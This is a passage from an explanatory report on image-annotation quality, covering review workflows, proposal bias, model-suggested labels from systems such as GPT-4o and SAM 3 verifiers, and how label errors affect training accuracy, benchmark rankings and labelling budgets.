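In the simplest workflow, a reviewer accepts a label, edits it or sends it back. This takes only one person's time, but it works only if that person notices the error. The reviewers of aerial images left many wrong damage labels unchanged, and internal QA at two of the four annotation companies in the surgical test removed almost no severe errors.

Asking several new people to vote costs more and removes most slips, but not the mistakes that most people share. The third workflow sends experts only the cases that annotators or reviewers can't settle. This takes little expert time, but the expert never sees a wrong answer that all the annotators agree on.

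### Feedback on outlines of calcium deposits

Reviewers can also prevent errors by explaining them. *Rethinking Quality Assurance for Crowdsourced Multi-ROI Image Segmentation* (Lu, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2023) tested this form of external QA on breast X-rays. Annotators outlined calcium deposits in the arteries, which are easy to confuse with other bright patches. The paper calls the annotators crowd workers, but they came from contracting firms that paid at least the minimum wage, so they were closer to professional annotators.

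One group started with five people and got no feedback, as reviewers accepted or rejected its outlines only after it had finished. The other group started with three people and did an extra pilot round. When reviewers rejected one of this group's outlines, they explained why. They also answered questions in a chat channel and added common mistakes to the written guidelines. The table shows the share of outlined images that reviewers accepted on the first attempt.

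| Stage | Group with feedback | Group without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First test (20 images) | 35% | 50% |
| Pilot | 85% | No pilot |
| Main job | 70% | 14% |

These figures exclude repairs to rejected outlines, so the difference in the main job reflects the quality of each group's work before correction. Feedback is a plausible cause, but the group that received it also had more practice. The groups were very small, and the reviewers who judged them had taught only one of them.

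The annotators spent longer on the outlines that reviewers rejected. In the main job, the group with feedback spent an average of 79 seconds on rejected images and 57 on accepted ones, probably because the rejected images were harder. A rule that flagged only fast work would have missed many of the rejected images. Times varied so much that Lu and colleagues advise against relying on them to judge quality.

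### Which labels to correct first

A requester who can't review every image has to choose which ones to check. Lu and colleagues ranked images by how much the annotators disagreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, but a single value for the whole image can hide missed objects. In one example, an annotator missed several small deposits and still had an alpha of 0.73 against the reference, because the two agreed on most of the other pixels. When the researchers calculated alpha only inside boxes drawn around each region marked in the annotator's labels or the reference, the average was −0.09, which is worse than chance.

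They tested several rankings on 675 images. About a third of the images needed attention by their definition, mostly because a reviewer had commented on them. The table shows how many of the first 20 images in each ranking needed attention. "All groups" includes the outlines from the group without feedback.

| Ranking | Without the group that had no feedback | All groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 30% |
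| Agreement over the whole image | 75% | 10% |
| Agreement in each region | 45% | 60% |
| Combined score from all regions | 70% | 45% |

Whole-image agreement was the best guide when all the annotators knew the task, but the worst when some did not. Poor annotators disagree with everyone, so their disagreement is weak evidence that an image is hard. The two region-based methods always beat random selection, though with only 20 images, each image changes the result by 5 percentage points.

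Disagreement is no help when each image has only one label. Bernhardt, Coelho de Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, use a model's predictions instead. Their method looks for labels that are probably wrong on images that are clear enough to fix. It scores each image as

Score = −ln p(given label) − H

where p(given label) is the model's probability for the existing label and H is the entropy of its prediction, −Σ p(c) ln p(c). Entropy is high when the model is torn between categories.

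Suppose two photographs have the label "goose" and the model gives "goose" a probability of 5% for both. For the first it gives "grebe" 95%, and for the second it gives "duck" 50% and "grebe" 45%. The scores are 2.80 and 2.14, so annotators check the first photograph before the second. The second label is just as suspect, but annotators may need several votes to settle it, and the same money could fix more labels elsewhere.

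In simulated relabelling of everyday photographs and chest X-rays, this approach corrected labels up to four times as effectively as picking images at random. Like other automatic error detectors, it can miss mistakes that the model has learned. It also leaves ambiguous images until last, although these may be the most important ones in medicine.

### Cheap corrections can make labels worse

Penquitt and colleagues (2025) combined automatic error detection with human correction for pedestrian labels in KITTI. An object detector proposed boxes, an error detector picked out the suspicious ones, and annotators answered a short question about each of those. Not having to draw these boxes by hand saved about 44 seconds per box compared with the quickest manual method.

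The researchers tried three ways of asking whether a box contained a pedestrian:

| Question | Average answers per box | Total time per box |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a pedestrian? | 11 | 38 seconds |
| Is it a real human, and what is the person doing? | 22 | 57 seconds |
| The same two questions, with more votes on disputed boxes | 33 | 78 seconds |

Most combinations of detectors found 150 to 200 of the 330 pedestrians that the original labels had missed or boxed badly, and took no more work than the least laborious manual search. But the single question also introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers conclude that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

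Chance explains part of this. If 60% of people would call a distant figure a pedestrian, a majority vote among 11 people will still reject it about 25% of the time. With 49 people, that falls to about 8%. A correction project reviews many doubtful objects, so some of its close votes overturn correct labels.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of asking two questions. The reference labels came from the same two questions with more votes, so if people misunderstood the questions, the resulting errors would not count against that method.

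Re-annotation can also fix one kind of error and leave another. Penquitt and colleagues later re-annotated four detection datasets, which at least halved the share of missing objects in each but did not make the categories more accurate. Experts found clearly wrong categories in an estimated 3% to 4% of the new labels, compared with 1% to 4% of the original ones, and the differences were not statistically significant.

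### People accept suggested labels too often

Proposal bias, the habit of accepting a suggested label when unsure, affects correction as well as auditing. Most suggestions are correct, so annotators get used to clicking "yes".

For the measurements mentioned earlier, Penquitt and colleagues took about 1,000 objects from each dataset, and from each of 11 groups of COCO categories, and had 11 people label each object without a suggestion. They also shuffled the categories so that nobody would repeat the same answer out of habit. The table gives the average share of votes for the suggested category with the suggestion, without it, and after a statistical correction.

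| Objects | No suggestion | With suggestion | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 73% | 90% | 81% |
| COCO, accessories such as handbags | 77% | 91% | 85% |
| COCO, furniture | 84% | 94% | 92% |
| Pascal VOC | 85% | 92% | 88% |
| Cityscapes | 83% | 89% | 88% |
| COCO, people | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| KITTI | 89% | 87% | 87% |

Some of the difference may come from the shuffling, which probably made annotators slow down. Answers without suggestions took about twice as long, so the researchers collected them only for a sample.

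The correction reduces the share of votes for the suggested category. If A is that share and δ is the estimated strength of the bias, the corrected share is

B = (A − δ) / (1 − δ)

For furniture, the researchers used a δ of 0.3, which lowers the suggested category's share from 90% to 86% and leaves the rest for the other categories. For kitchen items, a simpler method worked better. They multiplied the suggested category's share by 0.3 and rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If the suggested category, "cup", has 90% of the votes and "bowl" has 10%, the new share for "cup" is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.10), or 73%.

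Both methods leave a unanimous vote unchanged, so they can't help if all 11 people wrongly accept "cup". They also work better on averages than on single objects. For kitchen items, the correction removed 57% of the average bias, but it brought the individual soft labels only about 9% closer to those collected without suggestions. A requester can use it to estimate how common cups are, but not to identify reliably which objects labelled "cup" are bowls.

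### When GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators

The suggestions increasingly come from multimodal language models. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* includes a case study of how trained annotators respond to them. The annotators had already relabelled images from 625 ImageNet categories, and for 2,972 images they had rejected the original label and chosen a different ImageNet category. These were mostly hard cases, and the researchers assigned them at random for a second look.

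For each image, the annotators saw four answers in random order, without knowing their sources: GPT-4o's answer, the team's earlier label, the original ImageNet label, and the prediction of SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text. GPT-4o had disagreed with the team's earlier labels on about half of the images. The table, calculated from the study's totals, shows what the annotators decided about those images.

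| Decision | Images with one earlier label | Images with several earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the earlier label with GPT-4o's | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined the two | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept earlier labels without adding GPT-4o's | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Chose something else | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The annotators used GPT-4o's answer in about half the disputes. Where they had earlier given an image several labels, they usually kept those and added more. Where they had given only one, they now thought it completely wrong in just over half the cases, so training had not made them reliable on the hardest images.

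The study does not show that GPT-4o was right half the time. Annotators might have changed their minds in many cases if they had simply looked again without the suggestions, but the study did not test this. Proposal bias may also have favoured GPT-4o, although hiding the sources and showing several answers should have reduced it. GPT-4o's answer may sometimes have matched SigLIP 2's or the original label, so its own contribution is unclear.

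### Does a model alone beat crowd workers?

The ReImageNet team added these suggestions to its second pass through the validation images. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, annotators now see suggestions from multimodal language models, and SAM 3, Meta's outlining model, draws a dashed box around each object. Annotators can click a box to accept it, and the category's definition appears beside the suggestion. They also return to objects they had marked "not sure". This pass was still under way when the paper appeared, and the paper gives no count of the labels changed.

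The team concludes that a language model alone does better than crowd workers who lack substantial training or expertise, and that people and models together do better than either alone. This is a judgement based on the team's experience of annotating. The team did not compare crowd workers, a model and a combination of the two on the same images under the same conditions.

The team found that GPT-5.4's answer was correct for 77.6% of the 48,114 images that show an ImageNet category, while the original crowd-checked label was correct for 91.4%. This comparison is unfair to the model, which had to name the object in its own words before software matched its answer to one of 1,000 categories. The crowd workers only had to confirm a category that a search engine had supplied. A fair test would ask the model the same yes-or-no question.

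In a small test on weasels and their relatives, two AI models were more accurate than the original labels. An expert had identified the animals in 159 images from four categories, one of which the researchers had renamed because it mostly showed pet ferrets. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* reports that GPT-4o, choosing from all 1,000 categories, was right for 84% of these images, compared with 70% for the original labels. SigLIP 2's largest version reached 92%. But GPT-4o recognised only 18% of the polecats, despite its high overall accuracy.

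The way images are grouped can also affect a model's labels. When the researchers sent GPT-4o ten images at a time from a single ImageNet category, it often gave them all the same label. Its agreement with ImageNet's original labels rose from 76% to 86%, but its accuracy on the corrected labels rose only from 81% to 85%, because it was giving the category's name even to images that did not belong there. Human annotators often benefit from seeing similar images together, as ReImageNet's did, but a model may need them in random order.

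### AI verifiers

A model can check labels as well as suggest them. The training data for SAM 3 was built this way. One model outlined every object in an image that matched a short phrase, such as "striped cat". One kind of AI verifier then checked whether each outline was good and matched the phrase, and another checked whether any matching object was missing. People corrected the outlines in images that failed the second check.

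The verifiers were versions of the language model Llama 3.2, trained on human annotators' earlier decisions to accept or reject outlines. The makers report that the verifiers' accuracy was close to that of people, and that using them more than doubled the speed of annotation compared with people alone. Together, people and AI produced 52 million outlines for 4 million different phrases.

The separate check for missing objects is a strength because ordinary review overlooks these errors most often. But if both the first model and the verifier miss a distant cat, no person looks at the image.

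Models newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 may do better, but even GPT-5.4 did worse on images whose labels needed correcting. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports that, among images showing a single ImageNet category, GPT-5.4 was right for 81% of those whose original label was right but only 46% of those whose original label was wrong. The mislabelled images are hard for people too, so in some cases GPT-5.4 may have been right and the new label wrong.

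An easy precaution is to ask a model about the same image in several different ways and send the image to a person if the answers differ. This would catch unstable answers but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Testing models on labels that models made

Models' mistakes do more harm in a test set than their number suggests, because they bias the comparison between the models being tested. Suppose model A labels 1,000 test images and gets 900 right. If its answers become the reference labels, A scores 100%. Model B is more accurate, with 95% right, and its mistakes are unrelated to A's. B matches the reference on 95% of the 900 correct labels and is marked wrong whenever it is right and A was wrong, so it scores about 86%.

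A model related to A can also outscore B. Suppose model C gets 880 images right and 120 wrong, and 80 of its wrong answers are the same as A's. C scores 94% because it matches the reference on 860 correct labels and 80 wrong ones, so the test is now partly measuring resemblance to A.

Human review helps, but it has to be thorough. If people correct half of A's 100 errors, A scores 95% and B about 90%. They would have to correct about three quarters of the errors before B scored higher than A. Proposal bias makes this harder, because reviewers are more likely to accept plausible errors.

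The problem also affects projects in which people make the final decision. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* warns against testing models on labels that the same models produced, and acknowledges that suggestions may have influenced its own annotators. A requester can reduce the risk by taking suggestions from models that will not be tested on the labels, or by mixing several models' answers without naming the models. To measure any remaining bias, the requester can have annotators label a random sample of the test images without suggestions. If a model scores noticeably better on the images labelled with suggestions than on that sample, the labels probably favour it.

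## How much do label errors matter to models and their test scores?

Models can tolerate a fair number of random errors in their training labels, but they learn errors that follow a pattern. In one experiment, mislabelling 17% of the training images at random lowered a model's accuracy by about 2 points, while the same number of real human mistakes lowered it by 8. Correcting a test set changes most scores but rarely changes the ranking of models whose scores are far apart. It can change the ranking when scores are similar, or when only some of the models were trained on the same flawed labels. For training, a limited budget is usually better spent on more images than on repeated labels, provided that images are cheap and workers are reasonably accurate.

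### Deliberately corrupted bird labels

Van Horn and colleagues tested the effect of wrong training labels using NABirds, which experts had labelled. They corrupted 5%, 15% or 50% of the training labels by swapping them with the labels of randomly chosen images, trained classifiers on the result, and tested them on correct labels. At every level, the error rate rose by much less than the share of corrupted labels. With 5% to 15% of the labels wrong, it rose by about one percentage point.

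Label corruption added about the same number of percentage points to the error rates of two classifiers, one with 35% accuracy on all 555 categories and one with 74%. An extra point of error matters more to the better model because it is a larger increase relative to an error rate of 26% than to one of 65%.

The researchers also trained classifiers on real errors, using the Flickr search results for 40 bird species that experts had checked. They built training sets by keeping only images with a minimum number of crowd workers' votes:

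| Training set | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All search results | 6,475 | 78% |
| At least 1 vote | 6,467 | 78% |
| At least 2 votes | 6,080 | 77% |
| At least 3 votes | 5,002 | 77% |
| At least 4 votes | 3,410 | 75% |
| At least 5 votes | 1,277 | 68% |
| Images the experts approved | 5,257 | 78% |

The unfiltered results contained about 1,200 wrong images, yet they worked as well as the experts' selection. Requiring five votes discarded four fifths of the images and lowered the score by 10 points. The number of images mattered more than the share that were correct. In a separate test, halving the training set at random lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, and halving it again lowered it to 68%.

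Random errors do little harm because they partly cancel out. Suppose 40% of goose photographs have a wrong label, spread evenly over nine other birds. Each wrong label appears on about 4% of the photographs and "goose" on 60%, so "goose" is still the best prediction. But if annotators call every goose seen from behind a duck, "duck" is the only label for geese seen from that angle, and adding more photographs with the same mistake reinforces it.

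### Human errors do more harm than simulated ones

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of error directly. For CIFAR-10N, three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. About 18% of the individual labels disagreed with the original ones, as did 9% of the majority votes. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each CIFAR-100 image, and 40% of the labels disagreed with the originals.

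The researchers then simulated errors with the same rates of confusion between categories. If workers had labelled 10% of trucks as cars, the researchers also mislabelled 10% of trucks as cars, but picked those trucks at random. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on each version. The figures for simulated errors are calculated from the gaps the researchers report.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Human errors | Simulated errors |
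|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label if any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With the original labels, accuracy was 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, human errors lowered accuracy two to six times as much as simulated ones. The two kinds of error differed only in which images had the wrong labels. Workers tend to mislabel the trucks that look like cars, which gives the classifier a consistent pattern to learn.

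The two kinds of error did almost equal damage on CIFAR-100, perhaps because some of its classes are so often confused with one other class that it hardly matters which images are mislabelled. For "shrew", "streetcar" and "pine tree", workers chose one wrong label more often than the right one. Some of the answers counted as errors were also reasonable. For example, workers often labelled "flatfish" images "man" because they show a man holding the fish.

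The real errors in the bird photographs were much less harmful than those in CIFAR-10N. Many of the wrong search results probably showed something other than the 40 species, so they would not have led the classifier to confuse those species with one another.

Training methods designed for noisy labels can recover much of the accuracy lost to label errors. One of them, DivideMix, starts by separating the labels that look right from those that look wrong. Trained on one worker's label per image, it reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as with the original labels (95.4%). On CIFAR-100 it reached 71.1%, well short of the 76.9% with the original labels.

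### Training on refined outlines

COCO's outlines contain a systematic error. The drawing tool did not let workers cut holes in an outline, so the outline of a pair of scissors includes the empty space inside its handles. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* that detectors trained on COCO often fill in these holes too.

They corrected the dataset and called the result COCO-ReM, for "refined masks". First, they gave SAM, a predecessor of the outlining model SAM 3, a box around each object and a few points inside or outside it. They repeated this ten times per object and took a majority vote on each pixel. Next, they added missing objects, mostly from LVIS, a more exhaustive set of labels for the same photographs. Finally, they removed duplicates, such as an armchair outlined once as a chair and again as a couch.

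The researchers inspected every refined outline in the validation set and redid about 900. The training set was too large to inspect this way, so they used only the automatic steps on it. These steps increased the number of outlined objects by 27%, from 860,001 to 1,093,027.

The detector ViTDet-B did much better when trained on the refined labels than on the original ones. With the refined labels, it roughly matched ViTDet-L, a model about three times its size that was trained on the original labels. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharper outlines from that of extra objects. Some of the gain may also come from the training and validation labels sharing a style, because SAM refined both. In the comparison of COCO with Sama-COCO, each detector did best on labels like those it was trained on.

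### When corrected test labels change the ranking

Errors in a test set affect scores more directly. If 5% of test labels are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 75% scores about 71%. Random errors lower every model's score in roughly the same proportion, so they seldom change how models rank. Systematic errors can change the ranking, because models that make the same mistakes get credit for them.

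Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet before and after correcting its validation labels. The ranking over the whole set hardly changed, but on the corrected images alone it almost reversed. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. As mentioned earlier, the choice of images may have favoured ResNet-18.

The researchers then removed correctly labelled images from the test set at random, so that images with corrected labels made up a growing share of it. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share rose from 2.9% to about 9%. On CIFAR-10, an increase of 5 percentage points was enough for VGG-11 to overtake the larger VGG-19.

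A simple formula gives the crossover point for any two models. Suppose model A leads by g points on correctly labelled images, and model B leads by h points on mislabelled ones after correction. B overtakes A on the corrected test once the share of mislabelled images exceeds

g / (g + h)

The table shows the ReImageNet results from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. It gives accuracy on all images that contain an ImageNet category, and then on images with a single category, split by whether the original label was right.

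| Model | All images, original labels | All images, new labels | One category, original label right | One category, original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 77.2% | 45.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 93.6% | 43.0% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |

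The top three multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 points from the new labels. Supervised models such as EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet's own labels, gained at most 1.2. Part of the increase comes from more lenient scoring, because any of several answers can count as correct under the new labels.

On single-category images, EfficientNetV2 leads SigLIP 2 by 0.24 points when the label is correct and trails it by 6.22 when the label is wrong. SigLIP 2 therefore leads overall if more than 3.7% of the images are mislabelled, and 8.8% were. EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 16 points on correctly labelled images and trails it by 10.5 on mislabelled ones, so about 60% of the images would have to be mislabelled before GPT-5.4 overtook it.

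EVA-02 seems to have learned many of ImageNet's mistakes. Its score on the original labels, 91.3%, is almost the same as the share of those labels that are right, 91.4%. But it also makes errors on correctly labelled images, so to score that high it must have repeated the original label on at least a third of the images where ReImageNet rejects that label. A few of the rejected labels may be right, but probably too few to explain that many matches.

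The same two factors, what the models learned from and how far apart the models are, explain the results for object detection. Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on the original and corrected labels of four datasets, counting only objects whose category at least 80% of annotators agreed on. The table gives each detector's average precision on the original labels, then on the corrected ones. The first three detectors can look for any object named in words, and the other three learned from the datasets' own labels.

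| Dataset | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World | OWL-ViT | RT-DETR | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 56.9 → 52.1 | 44.5 → 43.8 | 28.7 → 28.6 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 47.1 → 43.1 |
| Pascal VOC | 80.0 → 73.8 | 69.6 → 65.4 | 52.8 → 49.2 | 70.3 → 64.2 | 74.4 → 67.4 | 61.2 → 55.6 |
| KITTI | 29.2 → 39.4 | 19.9 → 24.4 | 9.3 → 9.6 | 78.5 → 27.3 | 74.7 → 26.7 | 65.3 → 26.7 |
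| Cityscapes | 34.2 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 35.9 → 41.0 |

Penquitt and colleagues call the rankings largely stable. That is true of COCO and Pascal VOC, where only detectors within three points of each other changed places. But Grounding DINO rose from fourth to second on Cityscapes and from fourth to first on KITTI, where RT-DETR lost 51 points. The detectors trained on KITTI's labels had apparently learned to ignore the distant objects that its annotators skipped.

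The refined COCO outlines also changed rankings. Singh and colleagues tested fifty detectors trained on the original labels, and all of them scored higher on the refined ones. Mask2Former, which draws sharp outlines, overtook ViTDet-L, whose outlines are coarser. Mask2Former had lost points on the original labels because its outlines were more precise than the annotators'.

### More images or more labels per image?

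At 5 cents each, $1,500 buys 30,000 training labels, enough to label 30,000 images once or 10,000 images three times.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied this choice with simulated labellers on 12 datasets, none of them image datasets. Which option worked better depended on how accurate the labels were and how much the model could still gain from more examples.

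Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, later derived a rule for yes-or-no questions. Their method trains a model on everyone's labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often they disagree with the model, and retrains with the labels weighted accordingly. Unlike the Dawid–Skene method, it can therefore judge workers even if no two of them label the same image. For a fixed number of labels, the researchers prove an upper limit on the model's extra error that is proportional to

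√r / (1 − 2β)

Here r is the number of labels per image, and β is the average probability still assigned to the wrong answer given the labels. With one label from a worker who errs with probability ρ, β is 2ρ(1 − ρ). The table applies the formula to the $1,500 budget. Lower limits are better, and a limit of 1 corresponds to 30,000 images with one perfect label each.

| Worker accuracy | Majority of three is right | Limit with one label each | Limit with three labels each |
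|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 1.56 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 6.25 | 4.67 |

By this rule, labelling each image once is better if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. That threshold is for the worst case, and in experiments single labels were also better with much less accurate workers. In one simulation on CIFAR-10, only about a fifth of the workers were reliable and the rest guessed, but one label per image still gave the best model. Single labels also gave better results with the real crowd labels from COCO. With the standard Dawid–Skene approach, however, accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. A requester who trains an ordinary model may therefore need repeated labels even in some cases where the rule favours single labels.

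Cutting the bird training set to a third of its size would have lowered accuracy by between 4 and 9 points. On CIFAR-10N, replacing one worker's label with the majority of three raised accuracy by only about 2 points, with the number of images unchanged. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it favours labelling more images over collecting three labels for each.

Sheng and colleagues found that repeated labelling could have a considerable advantage when images are expensive to obtain. If each image costs 25 cents on top of labelling, perhaps because it comes from a drone flight, $1,500 buys 5,000 images with one label each or 3,750 with three. Choosing three labels then reduces the number of images by a quarter, compared with two thirds when images are free.

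A better worker can also replace several weaker ones. If three workers are independently right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best worker alone.

The requester can buy more labels for some images than for others. Sheng and colleagues got better results by repeating labels only on selected examples, such as those with conflicting labels. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, spent most of the budget on single labels, trained a model on them, and used the rest to relabel the examples most likely to be wrong. On four language tasks, this matched or beat both voting on every example and training methods designed for noisy labels. In the $1,500 example, the requester could buy single labels for 25,000 images and 5,000 further labels for those most likely to be mislabelled.

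The evidence for object detection is less clear. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that repeated labels did not always help much, but could be worthwhile on a tight budget. Repeated labels are also necessary to measure how much people disagree. Across ten image datasets, *Is one annotation enough?* (2022) found that several labels per image gave a better estimate of the range of answers than one did.

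It is worth collecting more labels per test image than per training image, because a larger test set does not remove a systematic error from the scores. Northcutt and colleagues recommend high-quality test labels even if the budget then allows only poorer training labels. Five labels each for 1,000 test images would cost a sixth of the $1,500. If most workers confuse the categories, it would be better to spend that money on an expert to label the test images.
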